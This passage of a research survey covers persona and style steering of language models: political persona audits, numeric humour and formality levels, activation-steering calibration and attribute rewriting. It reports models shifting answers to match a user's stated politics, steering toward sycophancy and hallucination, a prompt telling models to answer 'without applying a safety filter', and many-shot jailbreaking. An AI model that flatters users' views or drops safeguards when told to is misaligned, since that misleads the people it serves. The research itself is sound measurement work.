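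A single statement can have a large effect. When asked whether it often starts arguments, Llama-3-8B without any principles said it was an AI assistant without personal opinions. With one principle about ignoring other people's needs, it said it loved to stir the pot. The principle did not mention arguments, so the model had generalized from it to a broader disagreeable character. Someone who wanted a slightly less agreeable assistant would have got an exaggeratedly disagreeable one.

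### The steerability index

Let b be the share of a model's answers that fit a trait at baseline, and s the share after steering. In its simple form, the steerability index is s − b when the prompt is meant to strengthen the trait and b − s when it is meant to weaken it. If a prompt raises the share from 0.8 to 0.9, the upward index is 0.1. If another prompt lowers it from 0.8 to 0.3, the downward index is 0.5. A negative index means the share moved in the wrong direction.

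The published version uses probability distributions instead of single shares, because a share estimated from a limited number of questions is uncertain. For upward steering with k statements, the index is

γ⁺ = (W(p, p̂⁺) − W(pₖ⁺, p̂⁺)) / W(p̂⁺, p̂⁻).

Here p is the baseline distribution and pₖ⁺ is the steered one. p̂⁺ describes a model whose answers all fit the trait, and p̂⁻ describes one whose answers all contradict it. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. With plain shares, the three distances are 1 − b, 1 − s and 1, so the formula again gives s − b.

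The index measures movement from the baseline but does not adjust for how far the model could have moved. A model that starts at 0.8 can score at most 0.2 upwards but 0.8 downwards. In the example above, the rise to 0.9 covered half of the possible distance and the fall to 0.3 covered about 63%, so the two prompts were much closer in strength than their scores of 0.1 and 0.5 suggest.

The benchmark's main result was that the six models tested, two each from Meta, IBM and Microsoft, generally moved further down than up. With one statement, Llama-3-8B moved an average of 0.22 up and 0.56 down. But its baselines for the 32 traits average about 0.75, which leaves room to move only 0.25 up and 0.75 down, so one statement moved it most of the way to the limit in both directions. This comparison is rough because the published averages cover only four groups of traits, but it suggests that most of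 the asymmetry came from where the model started.

IBM's Granite-7B really was hard to steer. Its baselines average about 0.68, so it had more room to move upwards than Llama-3-8B, but it moved an average of only 0.05 upwards and 0.16 downwards. A model's starting point limits how far a prompt can move it, but a model with plenty of room may still move very little.

Adding statements usually moved the models further. The more capable models levelled off sooner, perhaps because one or two statements were enough to convey the trait. On some traits, though, an extra statement reduced the effect, especially with Phi-3-medium. Miehling and colleagues suggest that a long list of statements may resemble many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of bad behaviour. They suggest that a defence against this attack could also make a model less responsive to the list.

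The benchmark cannot detect side effects, because it tests each model only on the trait that the prompt is meant to change. A prompt that makes a model less agreeable might also make it less conscientious, and this would not affect the index.

### Twelve political personas on seven commercial models

Political questionnaires cover several kinds of opinion, so they can show whether a persona also changes views it was not meant to change. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview in May 2026. They wrote 12 personas: economically left, economically right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian, each at three intensities. The mildest used hedged language. The most extreme left-wing persona, "The Revolutionary Economic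 Leftist", regarded all wealth as theft.

Each persona was a paragraph of 70 to 250 words that addressed the model as "you" and replaced the usual system prompt. The models rated 70 political statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". There were 13 conditions, including the baseline, and each of the seven models completed the questionnaire ten times in each condition, for a total of 63,700 answers. The questionnaire scores the answers from 0 to 100 on four axes. The two main axes run from market to left-wing economics and from tradition to progress.

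The personas accounted for about 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis, while differences between the models' averages accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the personas' shares are high partly because they chose personas that covered the political range.

Bućan and colleagues argue that the models' low shares of variance are not guaranteed by the test's design, since rigid models would have produced a different result. But the shares must add up to 100%, so widely spread personas also make differences between models look small. Suppose a test uses two personas and two models, and the models differ by 10 points under each persona. If the personas are 80 points apart, the choice of model accounts for only 1.5% of the variance. If they are 10 points apart, it accounts for half. Bućan and colleagues cite another audit that kept the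 persona fixed and varied the wording of the test, where the choice of model accounted for more than 90% of the variance.

Averaged over the 12 personas, Kimi K2 moved 33.3 points from its baseline on the plane formed by the two main axes. DeepSeek moved least, at 24.0 points. The uncertainty ranges of models next to each other in the ranking overlap, so the exact order means little. The four extreme personas moved DeepSeek by an average of 37.8 points, while a neutral persona of about the same length moved it by only 3.9, so the effect came from the prompt's content, not its length.

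The baselines also differed more than their positions suggest. Without a persona, Qwen chose the neutral answer 81.6% of the time and Gemini 6.4%, so part of a persona's effect on Qwen was to make it take a side.

### Displacement, proximity and the left-of-centre baseline

Bućan and colleagues measured both displacement, which is how far a model moves from its baseline, and proximity, which is how close it ends up to the target. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model starts at 60 on an economic axis that runs from 0 (right-wing) to 100 (left-wing). A left-wing persona moves it to 92, and a right-wing persona moves it to 12. The right-wing persona has moved the model further (48 points versus 32), but the left-wing persona has brought it closer to its target (8 points away versus 12).

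The real results for economics follow this pattern. The table gives averages over the seven models for the most extreme persona in each direction. Displacement is how far the persona moved the model on the plane of the two main axes, and the last column is the distance left to the end of the relevant axis.

| Persona | Displacement | Distance left to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
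| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |
| Socially libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 |
| Socially authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 |

Six of the seven models started on the left of the economic axis, and Grok 4.3 started slightly to the right. All seven started on the progressive side of the society axis. A right-wing persona therefore had more room to move most of them, so it looks stronger when displacement is the only measure.

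That explanation works less well for the authoritarian persona, which moved the models further than the libertarian one and also brought them closer to its target. A third axis, from authority to liberty, fits these two personas better, and the models started near its middle, at about 56. The authoritarian persona lowered them to about 6, nearly 90% of the possible distance in that direction. The libertarian persona raised them by about 29 points, two thirds of the possible distance. Bućan and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the baseline, but the authoritarian persona was stronger even after allowing for that. Each persona had only one wording, so the authoritarian one may have been written more forcefully.

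### Political cues about the user

A prompt can also describe the user's politics instead of giving the model a persona. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, began each prompt with one line in which the user identified as a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat. They tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the 500 questions from an American opinion survey that divided the parties most.

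With neither a conservative nor a progressive line in the prompt, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions, depending on the model. The conservative line lowered this share to 14–43%, and the progressive line raised it to 85–93%. The paper's main measure compares the models' answers with the full distribution of answers in each party. By that measure, the rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one.

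Again, the baseline left the share little room to rise. The progressive line raised it by 10 to 17 points out of a possible 23 to 30, while the conservative line lowered it by 28 to 62 points out of a possible 70 or more. The shifts are much more similar as fractions of the available room than in points.

Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models furthest to the left at baseline moved furthest to the right, with a correlation of 0.80. They take this as evidence that models adapt to the person asking and do not resist conservative cues. But some of the correlation would arise anyway. If all six models gave the same answers to a conservative, the one that started furthest left would have moved furthest. With only six models, the figure is also uncertain.

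Another test suggests that the baseline was not neutral. The researchers asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. The models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time with no description of the person, 87% for a declared progressive and 19% for a declared conservative. When asked who was probably asking, they usually named a researcher, pollster or academic. A model's account of its reasons may be wrong, but the results fit the idea that models infer a certain kind of user from the survey question alone. Part of a "leftward" shift may therefore have happened before the researcher added a description of the person.

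Longer descriptions of the user have a similar effect if they state the user's politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models short user biographies that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education, then asked questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and up to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The other characteristics had small and inconsistent effects. Adding a customer's age to a system prompt therefore probably won't change the model's political answers much, but adding their political identity will.

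A separate test in the same study shows that a left-of-centre model need not always move further to the right. The team gave nine models prompts with wording and assumptions associated with one side of an issue, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Prompts from the side that liberal users tended to favour shifted answers by 0.74 points from the baseline, while prompts from the other side shifted them by only 0.23. The reason is unclear, and the baseline came from survey questions with their own wording.

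*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports a different result for multi-turn debates, where models were more receptive to left-leaning than to right-leaning users. The pattern remained when the researchers varied a user's position on the issue separately from the user's political orientation. The two studies measured different things, so a model can move a long way when a user announces that they are conservative and still be less likely to adopt a conservative's arguments in a debate.

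### Saturation at the extreme

Stronger wording did not always produce stronger views. Bućan and colleagues tested seven models, and five were less left-wing on the economic axis with the most extreme left-wing persona than with the middle version. When both main axes were combined, only three moved less, because Kimi and Qwen kept moving on the society axis. An operator who measured only total movement would have missed the economic reversal in those two models.

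Under the extreme persona, the models chose the neutral answer only 1.9% of the time, compared with 37.9% at baseline, so they were not hedging. Bućan and colleagues suggest that training may limit extreme answers, or that a prompt may have less effect once a model is near the edge of the range it learned. They also mention that the questionnaire may be responsible. A revolutionary might reject a modest tax on the rich because it leaves the economic system in place, and a questionnaire written for ordinary voters would count that answer as right-wing.

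The extreme left-wing persona brought the models, on average, within about eight points of the end of the axis. With so little room to move further, small changes in a few answers could reverse the order of the two personas. Bućan and colleagues warn that formal tests of saturation depend on how the data are grouped, and they present the counts as a description of what happened, not as proof of a reversal for each model.

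Stronger personas also made the models' answers shift in more similar ways. The researchers compared which of the 70 answers each model changed, and by how much. For the authoritarian personas, the average correlation between models rose from 0.46 at the mildest intensity to 0.77 and then 0.79 at stronger ones. A mild description can be interpreted in more ways, so an operator who switches to another model may find that a moderate persona's effect changes more than an extreme one's.

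A persona can also reduce the intensity of a model's views with little change in their direction. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models a centrist persona and had them take the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions with four possible answers each. On economic questions, Gemma 3 27B chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" 61% of the time at baseline and 21% as a centrist, but the share of its answers that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%. Asking a model for a numbered degree of a style tests this kind of control more directly.

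### Combinations of views that models rarely reach

Each of the 12 personas concerned one dimension of politics, but the models tended to pair left-wing economics with progressive social views and right-wing economics with traditional ones. To find out whether this was only a result of the personas, Bućan and colleagues wrote new ones that asked for two positions at once. "The Faithful Distributist", for instance, combined left-wing economics with traditional values, and "The Open-Market Modernist" combined free-market economics with progressive values.

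All seven models still ended up closer to their targets with the familiar combinations, left-progressive and right-traditional, than with the other two personas, by 5.8 to 12.9 points on average. The quadrilateral formed by a model's four average positions covered 32.9% of the possible plane for Grok 4.3 and only 10.6% for DeepSeek. These figures are lower limits, because the models might have reached other positions with other personas.

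A second set of personas combined economic views with views on authority and liberty. Qwen, Grok, GPT-5 and Kimi reached all four combinations, including left-wing authoritarianism and right-wing libertarianism. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed closer to their baselines, and each model's four positions covered between 12.8% and 15.3% of the plane. Six of the seven models again reached the familiar combinations more easily, while Grok reached familiar and unfamiliar ones about equally well.

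As a side effect, this second set of personas also moved the models' scores on tradition versus progress, which the personas did not mention. Each model's scores on that axis differed by between 32 and 62 points from one persona to another, and the right-wing authoritarian persona moved every model to the traditional side. An operator who wanted a character with firm views on markets and public order would also have got opinions on family and religion.

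Debevc and colleagues found a similar limit on smaller models. They tested four Gemma 3 models and four Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording and format for each persona. They measured the percentage of answers that leaned in the persona's direction. A model that ignored the content would score 50%, and the smallest model did so for every persona. With the authoritarian-left persona, the other seven averaged 74% on economic questions but only 48% on social ones. With the authoritarian-right persona, they averaged 67% on social questions. So on social questions these models could follow an authoritarian persona to some extent, but not when it was also left-wing.

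The models almost never refused to answer, so refusals do not explain the failure. Some of their written answers suggest that the questionnaire, rather than the models, may be responsible for some of the missing combinations. Playing an authoritarian leftist, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality, and rejected "an eye for an eye" because crime has social causes. A real authoritarian socialist might well say both, but the test counts them as libertarian answers. The questionnaire used by Bućan and colleagues has the same problem, since single items affect several axes, which makes some combinations harder to reach whatever the model does.

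### Labels, descriptions and examples

The effect of a more detailed persona depends on the size of the model. Debevc and colleagues compared short political labels with descriptions of several sentences that set out the persona's economic and social principles. The longer descriptions moved the larger models further towards the economic extremes, but made no difference to models with fewer than eight billion weights. Smaller models may be less able to work out what a description implies for each question.

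Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Plasticity* that personas in the system prompt generally had little effect. They told models to answer as a left-wing or right-wing person or political consultant, then asked them 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. GPT-4.1 and most of the small models barely changed their answers. Adding positions on nine topics, such as immigration and gun control, made little further difference. The clearest exceptions were Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano.

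Few-shot examples seemed to work much better than the earlier prompts. The team put political questions with their answers into the user prompt, and the model shifted further as the number of examples rose from one to nine. The examples differed from the earlier prompts in both form and position, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

The success was also partly illusory. When the researchers reversed the test questions, so that "yes" stood for the opposite view, most models moved in the wrong direction, as would happen if the examples had mainly changed how readily a model said yes. Gemma 2 2B and the two small GPT-5 models still moved as expected, so they had probably responded to the political content. Bianchi and colleagues also suspect that the models' training data included similar questionnaires.

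A tendency to agree can look like a political shift in other tests as well. In one variation, Debevc and colleagues told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". Without any persona, agreement with a statement of racial superiority rose by an average of 1.32 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and agreement with a statement in favour of astrology rose by 1.20. Since agreement also rose for astrology, the models had probably just become more agreeable, even though the change looks like a move towards authoritarianism on the political scale.

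The order of the answers can have a similar effect. A model that always picked "strongly disagree" because it came first would score 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of the Political Compass, on a scale from −10 to 10. Debevc and colleagues therefore reversed the order of the answers and their labels and averaged the results to cancel out this effect. With this averaging, a model that ignores the questions can also score near the centre, as the smallest Gemma model did.

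### How far the results apply beyond multiple choice

A closed question forces a model to choose even when a free answer would have been mixed. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the effect of personas. A model that would have written a balanced answer leaning slightly to the right has to pick "agree", so a small change in the lean can look like a change of side. To test whether the format was hiding refusals, they allowed DeepSeek to refuse, and it refused only 5 of 420 questions. They did not repeat this test on the other six models, and some newer models refuse more often. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' questions with biographies on the first attempt.

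Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the questions with biographies, even after retries, and failed more often when the user was conservative. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left the model out of that comparison. If they had kept only its usable answers, they would have measured the persona's effect only on the questions the model answered.

Political cues also shift free-text answers. In their tests of wording and assumptions, the same researchers asked for answers of up to 50 words and had three LLM judges rate the political position of each. Political wording generally affected free text less than multiple-choice answers, but assumptions built into the question usually affected it more. For the seven open-weight models, a model's answers in the two formats fell on the same side of an issue in 70.6% of matched cases. Multiple-choice results are therefore a reasonable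 guide to whether a cue has an effect, but a weaker guide to what the model will write about a particular issue.

Letting a model reason before it answers can also shift the result. In Debevc and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3's reasoning mode roughly halved the variation between prompts on social questions and moved the economic scores 0.33 points to the left. The reasoning and non-reasoning modes used different settings for choosing words, so the reasoning may not have caused all of the difference.

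Political personas changed the opinions that models expressed on a questionnaire more than their judgements about hate speech. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the questionnaire's economic scale at baseline, −7.42 as a Marxist and 6.94 as a supporter of free markets. Debevc and colleagues then asked the same eight models to decide whether posts were hate speech. The choice of ideology, the wording of the persona and the surrounding context each typically changed the average probability of a "yes" by 0.02 to 0.14. A change of 0.14 could matter for a post near the cutoff, but it is much smaller than the swing on the questionnaire would suggest, so an operator has to test a persona on content moderation to know how it affects that task.

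## Asking for a set degree of humour, formality or persuasion

The political personas set the strength of a view in words, and the most extreme description did not always produce the most extreme answers. An operator can also specify the strength as a number. For example, the bicycle shop might ask for humour at level 1 out of 4 and expect about one light joke per email.

*Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for a set degree of humour, persuasiveness, clarity, politeness, assertiveness or formality. The prompts gave the level as a fraction, such as "1/4", and explained that 0/4 meant none of the quality and 4/4 as much as possible. The models had three writing tasks, with 75 samples each: arguing for a claim, continuing a short story, and turning a few items of data, such as a player's name and team, into a description. The main tests used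 Llama 3.2-11B, Gemma 3-12B and Qwen3-14B, which have 11 to 14 billion weights.

### Scoring the order of the levels

For each sample, a model wrote five versions, one per level. GPT-4.1 then compared the versions two at a time and picked the one in each pair with more of the quality. It judged each pair in both orders, because LLM judges can favour a text for its position. Labroo and colleagues had first asked a judge to rank all five versions at once. On humour, one judge model put the first text it was shown in last place 67% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

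The comparisons produced a ranking, and the team measured how well it matched the requested order with Spearman's correlation, ρ. This is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and it averages 0 if they are unrelated. For five versions without ties,

ρ = 1 − (sum of d²) / 20,

where d is the number of places between a version's position in the requested order and its position in the judge's ranking. If the judge swaps levels 2 and 3, each is one place off, so ρ = 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. An average of 0.95 would result if half of the samples had one such swap and the other half were in perfect order.

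Three people also checked the judge. Each looked at six of its rankings and said whether they agreed. The total was 14 out of 18, with partial agreement counted as half a point. That is reasonable, but the check was small, and people may be more likely to accept a ranking if they see it before forming their own.

### One quality at a time

Gemma and Qwen usually got the order right when the prompt asked for one quality. Their correlations for humour were between 0.90 and 0.95 on all three tasks, and those for formality between 0.93 and 1.00. Llama was less reliable: excluding clarity, its correlations ranged from 0.66 for assertiveness in descriptions to 0.93 for formality in stories.

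Clarity was much harder to control. In arguments, the correlation was −0.02 for Llama, 0.52 for Gemma and 0.65 for Qwen, so Llama's clarity had essentially no relation to the level in the prompt. Control may be weak here because models normally write clear arguments, which leaves little room for the higher levels, and the lower levels require them to write badly on purpose. Gemma and Qwen reached 0.92 and 0.89 for clarity in stories, which can be obscure and still be good.

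### Two qualities at once

Labroo and colleagues then asked for two qualities in the same prompt, such as humour at 2/4 and persuasiveness at 4/4. In one test, they kept persuasiveness fixed while varying humour from 0 to 4, and averaged the results over the five levels of persuasiveness. In the other, they asked for a random level of persuasiveness in each of the five texts. The table gives the correlations for humour.

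| Task | Model | Humour alone | With persuasiveness fixed | With persuasiveness random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Llama | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| | Gemma | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| | Qwen | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Stories | Llama | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| | Gemma | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| | Qwen | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Descriptions | Llama | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| | Gemma | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
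| | Qwen | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Adding persuasiveness lowered control of humour in every case, slightly for Qwen and a lot for Llama. Qwen lost more control over persuasiveness, for which the correlation in descriptions fell from 0.99 to 0.83 when the level of humour was random.

The judge might cause part of the fall with random levels. If a forceful argument seems less funny to the judge than a mild one with the same jokes, random differences in persuasiveness will disturb the humour ranking even when the model has followed both numbers. This cannot explain the fall with a fixed level, because all five texts then had the same requested persuasiveness. The model may have made smaller differences between the levels of humour when it also had to be persuasive, or it may have mixed up the two requests.

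The interference also depended on the level of the other quality. When Gemma wrote descriptions, its correlation for politeness was 0.94 when clarity was at 4/4 but only 0.42 when clarity was at 0/4. Politeness is hard to judge in a text that makes little sense. In arguments, Gemma's correlation for persuasiveness fell from 0.96 with no humour to 0.77 with maximum humour.

Labroo and colleagues suggest that larger models, or those with more instruction tuning, are better at keeping qualities separate. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, since Llama and Gemma differ by only a billion weights. In additional tests of smaller models, Gemma 3-4B scored 0.95 for persuasiveness in descriptions and 0.94 when the prompt also set a level of humour. Interference is common, but even a small model can avoid it in some cases.

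### Correct order with the wrong spacing

Spearman's correlation (ρ) uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the levels are calibrated, meaning that each one produces the degree it names. Suppose a judge could score humour from 0 to 100, and the texts for levels 0 to 4 scored 10, 11, 12, 13 and 90. The order is perfect, so ρ = 1, but someone who asked for level 2 and expected a moderately funny text, at about 50, would get one barely funnier than level 0. Scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 would also give ρ = 1, and so would 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52.

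In Llama's arguments about online privacy, which Labroo and colleagues reproduce, the step from humour level 0 to level 1 looks much larger than the step from 1 to 2. Level 0 has no jokes. Level 1 compares internet users to people wearing neon signs and technology companies to nightclub bouncers, and level 2 opens with the same neon-sign joke. When the prompt also asked for persuasiveness at 3/4, even the version with humour at 0/4 contained a joke about the television show "Big Brother".

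Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested calibration directly in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* by comparing the number in the prompt with a score on the same scale. They gave Qwen3-8B settings such as "formality: 2/7" and had GPT-5-mini rate the results from 1 to 7. Each additional point requested raised the rating by only 0.32 points on average, so going from the lowest setting to the highest raised it by about 1.9 points instead of 6.

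Zhang and colleagues got a steeper response, 0.61 points, by changing how the software picks the next token. Let p₀ be a token's probability without a phrase such as "in a formal tone", and p₁ its probability with the phrase. Their method uses

log p = log p₀ + λ(log p₁ − log p₀),

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, and with λ = 1 it works like an ordinary prompt. If the phrase doubles the probability of "Dear", then λ = 2 multiplies it by four before rescaling. The effect levelled off at a λ of about 3.3. An ordinary prompt has no such multiplier, which may be one reason why its range is narrow. However, the test of this method also included negative values of λ, which push the text away from formality, so it covered a wider range than the slider from 0 to 3 that the team built for users.

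Neither slope is exact, because GPT-5-mini's ratings agreed only moderately with those of human raters, and its 7-point scale may differ from the one the writing model learned. The problem also affects models trained to follow numerical requests. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to write with a requested degree of pleasantness between −1 and 1. Requested and measured pleasantness correlated at 0.94, but requests for 1 produced text that measured only about 0.19 on average. The model that measured emotion was trained on mostly neutral text, so it may have rated strong emotion too mildly.

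Prompting alone probably does worse on that task. In *VA-DPO*, an earlier study of the same kind of training, Kim (2026) found that the trained model came 33% closer to the requested emotion than a system prompt did, and 25% closer than few-shot prompting. This implies that few-shot prompting came about 11% closer than the system prompt, a modest gain for an operator who cannot train the model.

### Words such as "slightly" and "drastically"

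Most prompt writers express degree in words, not numbers. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested ten such words on a commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The task was to divide employees' time, not to write in a style, which made the results easy to measure. For example, Tabach told the model that architects should spend "slightly" or "drastically" more time on innovation, and the model then set a percentage.

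The ten words produced only five typical answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%, "moderately" to 45%, and both "drastically" and "dramatically" to 70%. The rank correlation was still 0.845, another high correlation despite a coarse scale. Tabach did not test the instruction without a word of degree, so 50% may be the model's default response to a request for more. He also did not test people, who may use "slightly" and "somewhat" interchangeably too.

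The starting percentage often mattered more than the word. In prompts where innovation already took up 75% of the time, the model raised it to 80% for all ten words. When the starting figure was 89%, the model usually left it unchanged for "dramatically" but raised it to about 91% for "drastically". Smaller increases near 100% are sensible, but an operator would hardly expect those two words to have such different effects.

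When Tabach asked for a percentage, the model set exactly that percentage. A number works well in a prompt when it refers to a unit that the user and the model share. Formality has no such unit, so "2/7" doesn't specify exactly how formal a 2 is.

Larger models may handle these scales better. Labroo and colleagues tested none with more than 14 billion parameters, and Tabach's result for one commercial model is about allocating time, not these scales. But a high rank correlation on a larger model would not show that it produces the levels requested. Qwen3-14B ranked formality almost perfectly, yet the model of the same size that Cheng and colleagues tested missed requested levels of formality by about a quarter of the scale.

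### Calibrating activation steering

In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) dealt with the missing unit by measuring it. They trained a small network that takes a description of a trait, such as humour or sycophancy, and shifts a model's activations so that its answers show more of that trait. A strength setting determines how far the activations move. The number alone doesn't indicate how much of the trait the answers will show, just as the marks from 0 to 3 on a volume knob don't indicate decibels.

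The calibration has four steps:

1. The model answers ten questions several times at each of 13 strengths, and an LLM judge scores the trait in each answer from 0 to 100.
2. The team averages the scores at each strength and fits a curve that never falls. Where a higher strength happened to score lower, the fit averages the neighbouring points.
3. To request a score of 60, the team reads the curve backwards and takes the lowest strength at which it reaches 60.
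4. The model answers ten new questions at that strength, to check that the average really is close to 60.

The results for humour on the new questions were as follows.

| Requested average | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.3 | 21.0 | 17.9 |
| 40 | 34.1 | 38.3 | 40.0 |
| 60 | 64.4 | 63.1 | 53.2 |
| 80 | 79.3 | out of reach | 81.6 |

Across seven traits, steering missed the target by an average of 6.1 points on Llama, 6.2 on Qwen and 4.7 on Gemma. These averages include only the targets within the range of the fitted curve, which were 22 of 28 for Llama, 20 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma, so Gemma's lower average leaves out half of its targets. For optimism, only one of the four targets was reachable on each model, because the models were already optimistic and the steering could only increase a trait from its baseline.

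Some results missed their targets by a wide margin. With a target of 80 for hallucination, the confident invention of facts, Qwen averaged 61.3. High strengths could also make the text less coherent. At the highest level of humour, Llama scored 68.4 out of 100 for coherence, below the team's threshold of 75.

The targets are calibrated as averages over many questions, so single answers can be far off. In one example from a further-trained version of Llama, requests for sycophancy of 40, 60 and 80 produced answers to the same question that scored 83.4, 85.9 and 84.3. The model was already close to full sycophancy when asked for 40.

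These results do not show that activation steering controls humour better than prompting, because Jin and colleagues measured accuracy in points and Labroo and colleagues measured order. Calibration may also account for much of the accuracy that Jin and colleagues found. When they calibrated a simpler steering method on Qwen, it missed by 8.2 points on average, compared with 6.2 for their own method, though the two methods reached different targets.

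### Calibrating prompts in the same way

The four steps can be done without access to activations if wording replaces the strength setting. The bicycle shop could write ten instructions, from "Include a hint of humour" to "Make every line a joke", and try each on 50 old emails. It could then score the replies, choose the instruction whose average was closest to the target, and check it on 50 other emails. If "humour 3/4" produced the degree of humour the owner meant by 2/4, the owner would use 3/4.

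This could correct uneven spacing, but it could not extend the range. Suppose that formality ratings start at 3 (an invented figure) for the lowest setting and rise by 0.32 points per step, as in the test by Zhang and colleagues. The highest setting then gives about 4.9, so the owner would need different wording or examples to reach 6. Wordings also come in separate steps, whereas a steering strength can take any value, such as 1.4864. If one instruction gives 30 and the next gives 60, there may be no wording that gives a value in between.

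A calibrated prompt would also need regular checks, because the model may be retrained. A request for sycophancy of 60 required a strength of 1.49 on Jin and colleagues' first Qwen network and 0.87 after further training. An operator who rents a model cannot prevent such changes and may not be told about them.

Controlling two qualities at once takes much more work, because the same level of humour can have a different effect when the prompt also asks for persuasion. With five levels of each, the owner would have to measure 25 combinations instead of ten levels, and a third quality with five levels would make it 125. The scores might also show changes in qualities that the prompt did not mention.

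Even then, the wording would be right only on average. To control each reply, the owner could score it before sending it and ask the model to revise it if it missed the target. However, similar feedback without worked examples was not enough for the small models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

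## Rewriting a text along several measured attributes

Asking a model to make a text more formal may also make it longer or harder to read. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues checked for such side effects by scoring four attributes of every rewritten text, including any that the prompt had not asked to change. They used fixed formulas instead of an LLM judge, so the same text always got the same score.

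### Texts and goals as points

The four attributes are reading difficulty, formality, lexical diversity and length. The measure of reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs to follow a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

The formality score rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. Lexical diversity is the average number of consecutive words in a text before repetition brings the share of distinct words below a threshold, generally 72%. Length is the number of words.

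The team rescaled each score so that 0 and 1 mark the low and high ends of the usual range in 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and television synopses. For reading difficulty, 0 is grade 2.8 and 1 is grade 12.9. For length, 0 is 78 words and 1 is 1,509 words. Each text and each goal is then a point with four coordinates.

The main test used 64 source texts with 32 goals each, or 2,048 requests. Each goal changed three attributes by between 0.1 and 0.7 and left the fourth alone. The prompt described the goal in words, using "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. A goal might be a longer, much more formal text with slightly less diverse language. The prompt also included an instruction to change nothing else, even if the result sounded unnatural. The team drew the goals at random, so usually rare combinations such as "more formal but shorter"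 were as likely as common ones such as "more formal and longer".

### Steering error, miscalibration and orthogonality

The source text is z₀, the goal is z* and the model's output is ẑ. Steering error is the straight-line distance between the output and the goal, ‖z* − ẑ‖. Chang and colleagues split this error into miscalibration and side effects.

Miscalibration is the part of the error along the line from source to goal, divided by the length of the requested move. Orthogonality is the part perpendicular to that line, divided by the length of the move the model made.

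Suppose the bicycle shop has a repair guide for customers and wants a more difficult version for trained mechanics. The guide scores 0.5 for reading difficulty and 0.5 for formality. The shop wants to raise difficulty to 0.8 and keep formality at 0.5, but the model's version scores 0.7 on both.

- The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22.
- Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33, because the model made only two thirds of the requested change.
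- Orthogonality is 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.71.

In the original units, the guide was supposed to go from about grade 7.9 to grade 10.9 but reached only 9.9. Its formality score also rose from about 55 to 60, though no one had requested that change.

Orthogonality is 0 if all of the movement was in the requested direction and 1 if none of it was. It is roughly the share of the movement that the prompt did not ask for, but it is not a percentage, since a score of 0.71 means that the text moved as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one.

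Orthogonality also rises when a model makes all the requested changes but in the wrong proportions. If the requested change is 0.3 more formality and 0.6 more length, and the model adds 0.6 and 0.3 instead, orthogonality is 0.6 even though no other attribute has changed. Since the main test requested three changes at a time, some of the orthogonality measured there may come from wrong proportions rather than side effects on other attributes.

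"Slightly" and "much" are vague, so the team grouped the changes into the ranges used in the prompt before calculating the scores. A rewrite that moved an attribute by 0.3 therefore counted the same as one that moved it by 0.4.

### How far the rewrites missed

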